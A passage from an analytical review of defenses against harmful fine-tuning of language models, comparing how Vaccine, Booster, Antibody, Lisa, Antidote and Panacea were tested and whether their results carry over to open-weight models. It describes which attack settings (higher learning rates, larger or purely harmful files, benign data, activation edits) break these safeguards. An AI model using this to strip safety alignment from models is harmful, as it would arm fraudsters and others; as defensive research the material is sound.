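| VaccineBooster, Akram and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 1 | 500 | 2e-5 | None | Customer uploads a mixed file and controls nothing else; provider controls only alignment |

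Every paper in the table uses Llama2-7B as its default model, although Meta released it in 2023. The first four also share the same benign tasks and standard file size. Some of this inheritance is explicit. Booster cites Vaccine as the source of its learning rate, and Nguyen and colleagues say they follow earlier work in preparing their data and using LoRA. Shared authorship probably helped too, since Tiansheng Huang, the first author of Vaccine, also worked on Booster and Panacea. But Antibody comes from Monash University and VaccineBooster from the University of Louisville, so the threat model had by then spread beyond the group that devised the test.

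Reusing a test makes results easier to compare and stops researchers from inventing an attack that happens to suit their own defense. But the papers' versions of the test differ enough that their scores can't be compared directly, which is partly why each of these groups reran earlier defenses under its own settings.

Booster's batches have 10 examples instead of 5. The model still trains on harmful examples 2,000 times on SST2, but in 2,000 steps instead of 4,000, and only about 35 percent of batches have no harmful example. The adapter's rank rises from 8 to 32. This gives LoRA more parameters to train but does not necessarily strengthen the attack, because LoRA also multiplies its change to the weights by a constant, alpha, divided by the rank. Booster sets alpha to 4, so this factor is one eighth.

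Booster also shortened GSM8K training to 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, which removed most of the difference in the amount of harmful training between GSM8K and SST2. AlpacaEval is a small dataset, so its file has only 700 examples, but Huang and colleagues train on it for 100 epochs. This presents harmful examples 7,000 times, three and a half times as often as for the other tasks.

In Panacea, Wang and colleagues doubled the learning rate to 2e-5 and kept Booster's batch size, rank and 20 epochs. Because their defense acts after fine-tuning, it doesn't depend on how the provider aligned the model, so they could also test it on Llama2-7B-Chat, which Meta had aligned. This narrows the gap between the research model and a commercial one, but the provider still has to apply the defense before anyone uses the fine-tuned model.

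Nguyen and colleagues increased the harmful share of the default file to 200 examples in 1,000 and the batch size to 16. The model trains on harmful examples 4,000 times in about 1,250 steps, and only 3 percent of batches contain none. This is twice the harmful exposure of Vaccine's SST2 run in less than a third of the steps. They also averaged most results over three runs with different random seeds, which makes it easier to distinguish real differences between defenses from chance.

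Antibody also describes the danger a little differently. Its concern is that a customer who receives the compromised model could use it maliciously, whereas the survey worried more about a customer who wanted to frame the provider. In Antibody, the customer still controls only the data. The paper points out that alignment-stage defenses may fail when the attack has many steps or a high learning rate, and its experiments vary both. Booster's harmful score rose quickly with the learning rate, while Antibody's began to rise significantly only at 1e-4, ten times the default. These tests are useful to a provider that wants some freedom in choosing settings. The provider still has to run the training, because Antibody's protection includes a fine-tuning procedure that reduces the weight of examples that look harmful.

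Akram and colleagues depart furthest from the recipe's data. In their threat model, which repeats the mixture formula, the customer hides a small fraction of harmful examples among benign ones. In their experiments, they train for one epoch on 500 harmful examples and no benign ones (p = 1). They acknowledge the mismatch and describe the test as an undisguised harmful fine-tuning run. Without a benign task, they cannot measure whether the defended model still learns what the customer wants, or whether good task performance would hide the damage.

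An attacker who has the weights and no interest in an ordinary task would be expected to use a purely harmful file. The attack is otherwise mild. The researchers train the model for one epoch on 500 harmful examples at a fixed learning rate, which amounts to a quarter of the harmful presentations in Vaccine's SST2 run. The alignment is also much lighter than in Vaccine. It runs for three epochs at half the attack's learning rate, whereas Vaccine's alignment used a hundred times its attack's rate. Akram and colleagues tested each setting in a single unseeded run with ten harmful prompts, and they caution that the differences they found between defenses may be due to chance.

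## What a score under the recipe measures

Researchers using the standard recipe give each fine-tuned model two scores, one for safety and one for the customer's task. For the harmful score, they put M harmful questions to the model and pass its answers to a moderation model, a classifier from the BeaverTails project that labels each one safe or unsafe:

harmful score = 100 × (number of unsafe answers) / M

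Lower is safer. M is 500 in Vaccine's experiments, 1,000 in Booster's and 699 in Antibody's.

Fine-tune accuracy is the percentage of test examples from the customer's task that the model gets right. On SST2 and AGNEWS, an answer is right if it matches the label. On GSM8K, it is right if the final number is correct. AlpacaEval has no right answers, so Nguyen and colleagues report a win rate, the percentage of the time GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to a reference answer.

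The harmful score counts every unsafe answer equally, however dangerous or useful it is. In an example from Huang and colleagues' Booster paper, the question is how deep to bury a body so that a search dog won't find it. The model aligned with Vaccine replied that a Labrador would need to be buried at least three feet deep. The classifier labeled this confused answer as aiding violence, and gave another model's coherent answer the same label. An answer can also be labeled safe without being a refusal. Asked for the scariest way to discipline a dog, a model in their Vaccine paper recommended praise and treats, and the classifier labeled the answer harmless.

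### Why a provider needs both scores

A useless model can still get a good harmful score. Huang and colleagues tested a variant of Vaccine that adds random noise during alignment instead of the targeted perturbation. With the strongest noise, the harmful score fell to 16.6, far below Vaccine's own, but accuracy on SST2 fell to 46.6 percent, about what random guessing would get on a task with two possible answers.

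They also compared Vaccine with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older method that discourages changes to weights that mattered in earlier training. EWC's harmful score on SST2 was 50.6 at every harmful ratio they tried, so the harmful examples had no visible effect. But the model also learned less of the customer's task. On GSM8K, it solved 5.8 percent of the problems, compared with 23.4 percent for a model without the defense. Customers are paying for the model to learn their task, so a provider has to read the harmful score and the task accuracy together.

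A provider can't tell from fine-tune accuracy whether an attack has succeeded. In Vaccine's experiments with ordinary alignment (supervised safety training with no added defense), the harmful score was 11.4 points higher with a p = 0.2 file than with a clean one, but accuracy on SST2 was 94.2 percent in both cases.

An attacker doesn't care how accurately a model classifies the film reviews in SST2. A fraudster who wants phishing messages, for example, needs the model to write well and follow instructions. Fine-tune accuracy is a poor measure of these general abilities, especially when the task calls for one-word answers. A model could lose much of its ability to write a coherent paragraph and still label reviews correctly.

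An attacker would need to know how capable the model is after an attack. Booster's appendix comes closer to this by reporting capability before any customer's training, when Gemma2-9B solved 13.8 percent of GSM8K problems after ordinary alignment, 13.4 percent after Booster and 9.5 percent after Vaccine. In 2023, Yang and colleagues measured capability after an attack.

### Level and rise in Vaccine's results

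A defense can lower the harmful score by making the model safer whatever the customer uploads, or by reducing the damage that harmful examples do. Comparing the scores after fine-tuning on a clean file and on a contaminated one helps to distinguish these effects. The table gives harmful scores from three papers for files of 1,000 examples, and the last column is the increase from p = 0 to p = 0.2.

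| Experiment | Defense | Clean | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Huang and colleagues, SST2 | None (ordinary alignment) | 48.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 | 11.4 |
| | Vaccine | 42.4 | 48.2 | 56.6 | 14.2 |
| Booster, Huang and colleagues, SST2 | None (ordinary alignment) | 1.3 | 33.7 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| | Vaccine | 1.3 | 28.3 | 55.2 | 53.9 |
| | Booster | 1.9 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 23.6 |
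| Antibody, Nguyen and colleagues, GSM8K | None (ordinary alignment) | 2.1 | 15.6 | 23.9 | 21.9 |
| | Vaccine | 1.3 | 13.1 | 23.6 | 22.3 |
| | Booster | 1.4 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| | Antibody | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

In the first experiment, Vaccine's score on clean data is 6.2 points lower than ordinary alignment's. At p = 0.1, harmful data has raised the two scores by almost the same amount, 5.8 points for Vaccine and 6.6 for ordinary alignment. At p = 0.2, Vaccine's score has risen more than ordinary alignment's. Vaccine mostly lowered the level of harmful answers and did little to slow their increase.

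The result at p = 0.05 is more favorable to Vaccine. Its score was 42.8, only 0.4 points above its clean score, while ordinary alignment's score rose 4.0 points to 52.6. Huang and colleagues quote this 9.8-point difference in their introduction. Vaccine may therefore delay the damage from a small amount of harmful data. But its average advantage over all five ratios they tested was 6.8 points, hardly more than the 6.2 it had with no harmful data.

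These differences are small for a test with 500 questions. If the true rate of unsafe answers is 50 percent, the choice of questions alone gives a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, and training adds more random variation. Vaccine's 3.4-point advantage at p = 0.2 could easily be noise, and so could its larger rise. The figures give no sign that Vaccine protects against the rise at the higher ratios, but they also don't show that it makes a model more sensitive to harmful data.

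The starting harmful score is also strangely high. Vaccine reports a score of 43.8 in a row that appears to describe the defended model before any customer's training. If so, the "aligned" model already gave unsafe answers to more than two in five harmful questions, and the default attack added about four points. In Booster's experiments, models fine-tuned on clean data scored below 2. The alignment data may explain much of this difference, because Booster used 5,000 examples from an enriched version of BeaverTails.

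A provider can reasonably value a lower harmfulness score after fine-tuning, since its users only interact with the finished model. But papers present these defenses as protection against harmful fine-tuning, and the evidence for that is how much fine-tuning raises the score.

Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the file, with p fixed at 0.05. Vaccine's advantage was 8.2 points at 500 examples, rose to 10.0 at 1,000, and then settled near 6, with 6.0 at 2,500. Both models became more harmful as the file grew. At 2,500 examples, ordinary alignment scored 61.4 and Vaccine 55.4, about as high as after fine-tuning on the much more contaminated file of 1,000 examples at p = 0.2.

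### Booster reduces the rise

Booster's results show a different pattern, which fits its design. During alignment, it minimizes

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

Here w stands for the model's weights, f is the loss on safe answers and h is the loss on harmful ones. The second h in the brackets is the harmful loss after one simulated training step of size α on harmful data. The bracket therefore measures how much an attacker would gain from that step, and λ sets how heavily alignment penalizes the gain. A model that does well on this objective should be slow to learn harmful answers.

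On clean data, Booster scored 1.9, slightly worse than ordinary alignment at 1.3. At p = 0.1, harmful data raised Booster's score by only 6.4 points, compared with 32.4 for ordinary alignment. These differences are far larger than any plausible sampling error. Under the conditions of the test, Booster reduces the effect of harmful data, which is what the test is supposed to detect.

However, Booster's protection weakened as the attack grew. Its score rose from 4.8 at p = 0.05 to 8.3, 14.2 and then 25.5 at p = 0.2, with each increase larger than the last. Huang and colleagues call this rise a common weakness of alignment-stage defenses.

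The size of the file mattered even more. At p = 0.1, Booster's harmful score rose from 3.8 with 500 examples to 8.3 with 1,000, 33.6 with 2,000 and 50.9 with 2,500. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Vaccine, which scored 73.8 on the largest file, barely better than ordinary alignment at 75.3. The customer chooses how many examples to upload, so the hosted threat model already permits this attack. An honest customer may also want a large file. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test for Booster on GSM8K at p = 0.2, going from 500 to 2,500 examples raised accuracy from 13.3 to 19.9 percent and the harmful score from 1.6 to 44.5.

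These results also show that p is an unreliable measure of an attack's strength. A file of 1,000 examples with p = 0.2 and one of 2,000 with p = 0.1 both contain 200 harmful examples, and Booster's training runs present each of them 20 times. Yet the larger file produced higher harmful scores, 74.0 versus 61.7 for ordinary alignment and 33.6 versus 25.5 for Booster. One likely reason is that the larger file doubles the number of training steps. Adam rescales its updates, so a weaker harmful signal in each batch doesn't shrink them in proportion, and twice as many steps can move the weights farther.

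Booster's advantage also depended on the task. It reduced the harmful score by 25.4 points on SST2 and 23.6 on AGNEWS, but by only 4.0 on AlpacaEval, from 40.7 to 36.7. The smaller reduction may be because AlpacaEval is the task most like the travel agency's, or because it has by far the longest training run in the recipe.

In the comparison of tasks, ordinary alignment has a harmful score of 14.8 on GSM8K. The appendix lists the same score for p = 0.05 and 23.2 for p = 0.1, so the GSM8K column seems to use half the default share of harmful data. The score of 23.2 is still lower than the 33.7 for SST2, but the gap is 10.5 points instead of 18.9.

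### Antibody and the hybrid defense

Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody at harmful ratios up to 0.25. Its score on GSM8K stayed between 0.95 and 1.29, while ordinary alignment's rose from 2.05 to 27.85. Vaccine's and Booster's scores also rose more than Antibody's.

This is largely because Antibody changes the customer's training run as well as the alignment. For each example in a batch, it compares how likely the model is to give the customer's answer with how likely it is to give a stock refusal. It gives little weight to examples for which a refusal is relatively likely, since an aligned model should be more likely to refuse a harmful request than to answer it. Nguyen and colleagues measured what each part contributes at p = 0.2. The first part, an alignment method closely related to Booster's, reduced the harmful score from 23.9 to 13.0. Adding the weights during fine-tuning reduced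 it to 4.4, and a further alignment term that helps those weights work reduced it to 1.2.

Nguyen and colleagues also independently tested the earlier defenses. Booster still reduced the rise in score considerably, but Vaccine didn't. At p = 0.25, Vaccine scored 29.3, slightly above ordinary alignment. On SST2 at p = 0.2, it scored 44.2 and ordinary alignment 36.3, so the defense seemed to make the outcome worse. The experiments used larger batches and different data, which may account for some of the disagreement with the results in the Vaccine paper.

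A score may depend a good deal on the data. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the alignment, attack and test examples overlap in the harmful dataset Booster used, so they built three separate sets. If a test question also appears in the alignment data, the model may have memorized a safe answer to it, which makes a defense look better. Overlap between the attack and test data has the opposite effect, so it is hard to say which way the older scores are biased.

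Of these four papers, only Antibody varies the learning rate and the number of epochs in its main comparisons. Booster's harmful score rose significantly between 10 and 100 epochs, while Antibody's score stayed below 10. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that Antibody is not robust to large learning rates, so a stable harmful score across harmful ratios doesn't imply stability across learning rates.

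VaccineBooster, the hybrid defense from September 2026, can't be placed in this pattern. Akram and colleagues varied the strengths of its two components but not the harmful ratio or the learning rate, and they didn't include a model with ordinary alignment. They also used different measures, mainly the average score from OpenAI's moderation service, which runs from 0 to 1. After the attack, that score was 0.315 for the hybrid, 0.401 for Booster alone and 0.411 for Vaccine alone. They didn't measure it before the attack, so the rise can't be calculated.

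All three models refused all ten test prompts before the attack. Afterward, the Booster model refused five, the Vaccine model three and the hybrid two, so the hybrid refused least often despite having the best moderation score. When Akram and colleagues trained the hybrid again with the same settings, it refused four. They calculate that the difference between five refusals and two isn't statistically significant, and that a test would need about forty prompts to detect a gap of that size reliably.

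Their third measure counts words associated with harm, and the count fell after the attack for two of the three defenses. Refusals tend to contain words such as "illegal" and "harmful," so a model could score better simply because it stopped refusing. The recipe's trained classifier is a more sensible measure than a word list, but its scores still depend on what it was built to recognize.

### The claim that a table supports

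Papers usually summarize a table of this kind by averaging across a row:

average harmful score = (1/K) Σₖ HS(T(w, Dₖ, s))

Here w is the defended model's weights, Dₖ is one of K customer files, T is the training procedure, s is its settings, and HS is the harmful score of the resulting model. The files differ in harmful ratio, size or task, but s is the same for all of them, apart from a few adjustments for particular tasks.

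Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B with Booster, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 SST2 examples for 20 epochs, with a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of 10. Its harmful score averaged 10.9 across five harmful ratios from 0 to 0.2, compared with 33.6 for the same model with ordinary alignment. This is good evidence for a specific claim, that Booster helps a provider who fine-tunes with similar settings on similar data.

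Such an average describes a mix of customers, including one who uploads no harmful data, but a malicious customer uploads whichever file works best. Booster's average without the clean file is 13.2, but its score is 25.5 at p = 0.2 and 50.9 with 2,500 examples at p = 0.1. Averaging over tasks can also hide a high score. Antibody's mean harmful score across four tasks is 7.0, but it scored below 1.5 on three of them and 24.2 on AlpacaEval.

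A provider could correct for this by looking at the worst entry in the table instead of the mean. The worst entry still wouldn't cover a different optimizer, a higher learning rate or training all the weights, because every entry in the row uses the same s, which the defender's side chose.

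## Which defenses remain once the weights are released

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any defense that requires the developer to act later works only if someone else does it instead. In their survey, Huang and colleagues sort most defenses by whether they act during safety alignment, during fine-tuning on the customer's data, or between fine-tuning and deployment. They had a hosted service in mind, but a defense's timing also largely determines whether it can protect a model that strangers have downloaded.

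### Defenses that act during alignment

Huang and colleagues developed Vaccine after comparing a model's hidden embeddings, the vectors its attention layers produce as it reads a prompt, before and after fine-tuning. On the alignment data, these embeddings moved farther when the customer's file contained more harmful examples. If a layer turns an input x into Wx, and fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, the output moves by ΔWx. The researchers conjecture that after a large enough shift, the embeddings no longer represent the prompt correctly and the model forgets its safe answers.

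Vaccine therefore simulates the shift during alignment and trains the model to withstand it:

min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} (1/N) Σᵢ L(w, ε; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a harmful prompt, yᵢ is its safe answer, and ε is a set of vectors, one added to the embedding at each layer. L is the loss on the safe answer with those vectors added. The inner maximization searches for the ε of total size ρ or less that raises this loss the most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low despite that ε.

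Finding the worst shift exactly would take too long, so Huang and colleagues treat the loss as a straight line near the current embeddings. The best shift for layer l is then

ε_l = ρ ∇_{e_l}L / ‖∇L‖

where e_l is that layer's embedding and ‖∇L‖ is the size of the gradients for all the layers together. Layers where a small shift does more damage receive more of it. Each training step needs two passes through the model, one to find the shift and one to train against it. This doubled the time per step on Llama2-7B from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, but a provider pays that cost only once.

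The defender chooses ρ but can't make it arbitrarily large. When Huang and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 10, the harmful score fell by about ten points, but accuracy on SST2 also fell, from 94.4 to 89.0 percent. Someone who later fine-tunes the model can move its embeddings farther than the defender's ρ allowed for.

Booster works on the weights instead of the embeddings. It penalizes the drop in harmful loss h produced by a simulated step of harmful training. When the step size α is small, this drop is roughly α‖∇h(w)‖, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the slope of h. Booster favors weights at which the model answers safely and h is nearly flat in every direction.

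At each step, Huang and colleagues move the weights against this combined gradient, in which f is the loss on safe answers:

∇f(w) + λ[∇h(w) − ∇h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

The three terms require three passes through the model: one on safe answers, one on harmful answers, and one on the same harmful answers after the simulated step. An exact calculation would also need second derivatives, which take a great deal of computation for a large model, so the method treats that part as constant.

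A flat harmful loss should slow the start of an attack. But the penalty accounts for only one training step, and an attacker who keeps training can leave the flat region. This may be why Booster protected the model much less when the customer's file was larger and training took more steps.

The survey also covers alignment-stage defenses with more drastic aims. TAR simulates harmful training and tries to keep the harmful loss high afterward, whereas Booster only limits how much it falls. With CTRAP, the developer trains the model during alignment so that a training step toward harmful answers would also make it reply to ordinary questions with gibberish, such as "error error" when asked for 1 + 1. If this works, the attack would ruin the model for the fraudster who wants phishing messages.

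The developer completes all of these methods before release, so the downloaded weights already contain the defense, and a hostile user has to overcome it. The survey lists filtering the pre-training text as a separate, earlier kind of defense. This section groups it with the alignment-stage methods because its effects are also in the weights before release.

### Defenses that change the fine-tuning run

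Fine-tuning-stage defenses leave the aligned model as it is and change what happens to it next. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, have the provider alternate between two datasets. The provider trains on safe answers to harmful prompts for K₁ steps, then on the customer's file for K₂ steps, and repeats the cycle. If g is the loss on the customer's file, each cycle approximately solves two problems:

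w̃ₜ₊₁ = argmin_w f(w) + (μ/2)‖w − wₜ‖²

wₜ₊₁ = argmin_w g(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖²

The squared distance, called a proximal term, penalizes the model for moving far from the point where training on the other dataset stopped. The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty.

Huang and colleagues added the proximal term because simple alternation worked poorly when the provider cut safety training to save money. The harmful score was 46.0 with 500 of every 1,000 steps on safety data, 48.4 with 100, and 51.6 with none. When safety data got few steps, the long runs on the customer's file moved the model toward weights that suited only that file. The proximal term limits how much training on one dataset undoes the effects of training on the other.

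Lisa requires whoever fine-tunes the model to obtain a safety dataset, spend half the training steps on it and add a proximal term to the loss. Nothing in the released weights enforces this, so a fraudster who has downloaded them can avoid Lisa by running ordinary fine-tuning.

Data filtering also depends on the provider, who has to see the file. According to the survey, the BeaverTails moderation model, the classifier that usually produces the harmful score, misses 7.71 percent of harmful examples and wrongly flags 3.64 percent of harmless ones. In a standard file with 100 harmful examples and 900 ordinary ones, it would let through about 8 of the harmful examples and remove about 33 of the ordinary ones, leaving a file that is about 0.9 percent harmful.

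That's a large improvement, though perhaps not enough, since the attack by Pelrine and colleagues on OpenAI's service worked with a similar share. More elaborate filters flag unusual patterns in the examples' embeddings, or the examples that would most damage the model's safety in training. All of these filters require access to the data and someone willing to delete the bad examples. After release, a fraudster could use the same classifier to keep the harmful examples and throw away the rest.

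### Defenses that repair the model afterward

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, let the harmful fine-tuning run its course and then try to delete the weights responsible for harmful answers. To find them, they run the fine-tuned model on a set D of 2,000 harmful prompts with harmful answers and give each weight a score:

score_j = (1/|D|) Σ_{X ∈ D} |w_j| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here w_j is the weight and ‖X_j‖₂ is the size of the input it multiplies on example X. A weight of 0.5 with an input of size 4 scores 2, while a larger weight of 2 with an input of size 0.1 scores only 0.2 because it adds little to the result. Antidote sets the top-scoring 20 percent of weights to zero, or 5 percent when the customer's task is GSM8K.

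Researchers devised this score to shrink models by deleting the lowest-scoring weights. Antidote deletes the highest-scoring ones, which is riskier because a weight that helps the model write a harmful answer may also help it write an ordinary one. Even so, average accuracy on SST2 fell by only about two points.

Panacea adds something to the weights instead of deleting them. Wang and colleagues noticed that random noise could make a harmful fine-tuned model safer, but strong noise destroyed its ability to do the customer's task. They therefore looked for a more selective change:

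max_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} λ[h(w + ε) − h(w)] − g(w)

In this formula, ε is a change to the weights, and ρ limits its size. The best ε is a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the harmful loss fastest. While the provider trains the model on the customer's file, it also adjusts w so that this step will raise the harmful loss as much as possible. When training ends, the provider serves the model with weights w + ε.

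For a small step, the bracket is roughly ρ‖∇h(w)‖, so Panacea rewards the steepness that Booster penalizes. This makes sense on a hosted service, where the provider takes the last step uphill on h and the customer never gets the weights. If the provider released the weights, a little harmful training could probably take the model back down the same slope.

Panacea is also less separate from fine-tuning than its category suggests, because the provider computes ε during the customer's training run and adds it afterward, and so has to control both stages. Antidote needs only the finished model and a set of harmful examples, so it is easier to use on a model that someone else trained. But someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals has no reason to run Antidote.

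A company that fine-tunes a model as a medical assistant, for example, could use Antidote to prune it before publishing the weights. That would help if the company's own training had damaged the model. It would not make the model particularly resistant to the next person's training, because Antidote only removes harm that has already occurred.

### Who controls each step

In an appendix to the survey, Huang and colleagues compare what attackers and defenders can do in several situations. Their entries for hosted fine-tuning and for open weights with a hostile user are as follows.

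| Situation and party | Safety alignment | Fine-tuning | Deployment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service: customer (attacker) | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| Hosted service: provider (defender) | Yes | Partial | Yes | No |
| Open weights: user (attacker) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights: publisher (defender) | Yes | No | No | No |

The customer and the provider each have partial control of hosted fine-tuning, presumably because the customer supplies the data and the provider runs the training. With open weights, the publisher controls only alignment. Lisa requires control of fine-tuning, Antidote requires control of the model between fine-tuning and deployment, and Panacea requires both. The publisher can therefore use only Vaccine, Booster and similar methods, which are applied during alignment.

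Huang and colleagues are pessimistic about defending open-weight models because of pre-training, since some of the internet text that models learn from may come from nasty websites. That's a fair worry, but it applies equally to a hosted model with the same pre-training. With open weights, though, the publisher can't step in when the harmful knowledge resurfaces. The publisher can still filter the text before training, which makes sense if pre-training is the root of the problem.

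Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for open-weight models in *TamperBench*. They write that fine-tuning-stage and post-fine-tuning defenses "presuppose centralized control over fine-tuning," so these mainly suit commercial providers. Nobody can enforce them on people who download a model and adapt it without oversight, so their benchmark of attacks on open-weight models concentrates on alignment-stage defenses, including their own versions of Booster and TAR.

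The table also shows that open-weight users control inference, so they can attack the model without fine-tuning it. They can change its internal activations as it runs or replace some of its weights directly. A defense against harmful fine-tuning may remain in the downloaded file and still do little against these attacks.

### When the user wants the defense

Suppose the travel agency downloads an open-weight model and worries that training it on 600 past exchanges will weaken its refusals. Lisa's code is public, and so is BeaverTails, which contains safe answers the agency could use as alignment data. The agency can run Lisa on its own computers just as well as a provider could. A fine-tuning-stage defense can therefore be used after release, as long as the person training the model chooses to use it.

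If the agency split the training steps evenly between the two datasets, it would need twice as many steps to train on its own data for as long as before. The model might also fail to learn the house style. When Huang and colleagues tested Lisa for comparison with Antidote, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 SST2 examples got only 34 percent of the answers right, against 95 percent without the defense. With 5,000 examples, accuracy with Lisa was 93 percent. Different settings might suit a small dataset better, but a developer in a hurry could reasonably give up on the defense.

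A published fine-tuning-stage defense such as Lisa can help prevent what Hossain and colleagues call accidental tampering, in which a developer weakens a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose. It still doesn't stop the fraudster, who can choose not to use it. Calling the downloaded model itself protected would be misleading, because the protection depends on whether each user applies the defense.

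Defenses that work at two stages may keep only part of their protection once the weights are released. A publisher who aligned a model with Antibody's method could pass on the protection from that stage to everyone who downloads it. But much of Antibody's improvement came from its changes to the customer's training run, which an attacker would leave out.

### When the learning rate stays with the provider

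An alignment-stage defense can be present in the released weights even if its good test results depended partly on the provider. For example, a publisher could align a model with Vaccine and would need to do nothing more after releasing the weights, but Vaccine's original tests also relied on the provider's low learning rate of 1e-5.

In *Antidote*, Huang and colleagues tested how the choice of learning rate and number of epochs affects four defenses. They raised the learning rate while training for 20 epochs, then increased the number of epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5. Two of the defenses, Vaccine and RepNoise, are applied at the alignment stage. RepNoise tries to turn the model's internal representation of harmful text into random noise. The other two, Lisa and LDIFS, are applied at the fine-tuning stage. LDIFS tries to keep the model's representations close to those of the aligned model.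 All four tended to have higher harmful scores when the learning rate was higher or the training longer.

The proposed explanation depends on when the defense is applied. Larger or more numerous updates can overpower resistance that the developer built in beforehand. They can also move the model so far from its aligned starting point that Lisa's proximal term, or the similar constraint in LDIFS, fails to keep it close.

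These experiments still concerned a hosted service. Huang and colleagues tested a higher learning rate because, they argue, some customers' tasks need one. This weakens the survey's case for 1e-5, which rested on SST2. Their main tests of Antidote used 1e-4, with 5,000 examples by default. Under those settings, Vaccine's harmful score averaged 73.7 across five harmful ratios, compared with 73.5 for ordinary alignment. The file and the LoRA adapter also differed in size from those in Vaccine's original tests, so the higher rate may not account for the whole loss of protection.

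Wang and colleagues found the same weakness by training for more steps on a file with 10 percent harmful data. Vaccine and RepNoise slowed the model's return to harmful answers but didn't prevent it. In their Booster paper, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had broken TAR and RepNoise in what they call "corner" cases, but argue that work on alignment-stage defenses should continue. A provider may be able to keep customers from creating such cases, but with open weights the attacker chooses the training setup, and a learning rate of 1e-4 is not unusual.

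Knowing when a defense acts rules out the methods that a hostile user can decline to run, but it doesn't show whether the others protect released weights. Those have to be tested in training runs with settings an attacker might choose, because the publisher of a model trained with Vaccine can't make users fine-tune it at a learning rate of 1e-5.

Antidote was a response to defenses' sensitivity to the learning rate and number of epochs used in fine-tuning. It acts on the model after fine-tuning, so its design doesn't depend on either setting. This approach is sensible for a provider, but a publisher of open weights can't use it because the attacker already controls the model by then.

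## The argument from hosted service to open weights

A good score under the standard recipe is evidence that a defense helps a provider. To conclude that the defense also protects a model whose weights are public, one needs three premises:

1. The defense kept the harmful score low under the recipe.
2. The defense acts through the model's weights alone.
3. The recipe's attack configurations represent, or at least bound, what someone who holds the weights would do.

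An attack configuration is a complete choice of data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule, number of steps and which parameters to train. If all three premises hold, the defense protects an open-weight model.

The argument needs the premise about configurations because a defense that can be used on both hosted and open-weight models may not work equally well on both. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) write in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that alignment-stage defenses apply to both kinds of model because the developer installs them before fine-tuning. They don't infer from this that the defenses work equally well on both, and they tested their own defense, BECON, both under a service's conditions and with an attacker who controls the training.

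The premise about weights excludes Lisa, Antidote and every other method that needs a provider. When a defense has several parts, *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defenses against malicious fine-tuning, considers only those a developer can apply before release. The recipe's attack configurations determine whether the argument works for the remaining defenses, and "represent" and "bound" set very different standards for those configurations.

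### Average-case safety and worst-case security

Aviation and nuclear power have long had separate rules for safety, which concerns accidents, and security, which concerns people who intend harm. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to AI. Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so engineers can estimate how often each kind occurs and reduce the expected harm. Attackers, however, look for the weakest point, and an attacker who knows about a fault can trigger it every time, even if an ordinary user would trigger it only once in a million times.

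For fine-tuning, let H(w, c) be the harmful score of a model with weights w after training under configuration c. The two aims are then

safety: minimize the average of H(w, c) over the configurations people ordinarily use

security: minimize the maximum of H(w, c) over the configurations an attacker could use

Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 configurations leave a model with a harmful score of 2, and the other leaves it with a score of 80. The average is about 2.1, which is excellent for safety, but an attacker who finds the bad configuration gets a model that scores 80.

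Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, use this distinction to separate the question of whether an average user will remove a released model's safeguards by accident from the question of whether any adversary can remove them on purpose. They give an example of how an average can mislead. TAR's developers reported its mean result against 28 attacks, most of them variations on the same fine-tuning run. The only two attacks that used LoRA both broke the defense, but they made up a fourteenth of the average.

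If the recipe's configurations represent common practice, its scores can support a claim about average-case safety for people who follow that practice. A claim about security against an attacker requires configurations at least as damaging as any the attacker would choose.

### Data, optimizer, schedule and goal

Someone who has the weights doesn't need to get past a filter or learn a customer's task, so they have no use for the benign data that makes up nine-tenths of the standard file. In their survey, Huang and colleagues report that the harmful score rose substantially as training on purely harmful data continued, but changed little during training on SST2 alone. BECON's results fit this pattern. In the hosted test on Llama-2-7B, with 200 harmful examples in a file of 1,000 and GSM8K as the customer's task, the harmful score was 3.7. When trained only on harmful data, the same kind of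 model scored 1.0 after 5 epochs, 27.5 after 20 and 50.2 after 50. Nguyen and colleagues didn't design the two tests as a matched pair, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the benign data alone.

The attacker can also choose harmful data that the defender didn't anticipate. Nguyen and colleagues warn that BECON may protect less well against harmful behavior unlike that in the data used to build it. A fraudster's phishing messages might differ enough to weaken its protection. Even harmless data can be enough for an attack. In a re-test by Qi and colleagues, 100 benign examples largely undid RepNoise. But some harmful data is hard to get, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say it is unclear how far the need for training data holds attackers back. This need might stop someone who requires expert knowledge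 of weapons, but it would hardly hinder the fraudster, who can collect phishing messages from any spam folder.

The choice of optimizer matters because some defenses work by making a particular kind of optimizer slow. Part of BECON does this by changing the curvature of the harmful loss. Imagine the loss as a long valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently toward the lowest point. A large training step would bounce from side to side, so the steep sides limit the learning rate, and at that rate progress along the floor is slow. The condition number

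κ = σ_max / σ_min

compares the greatest curvature with the least. For plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped (strongly convex) loss, a standard result guarantees that the squared distance to the lowest point shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 1/κ per step. With κ = 100, about 460 steps guarantee a hundredfold reduction. With κ = 10,000, it takes about 46,000.

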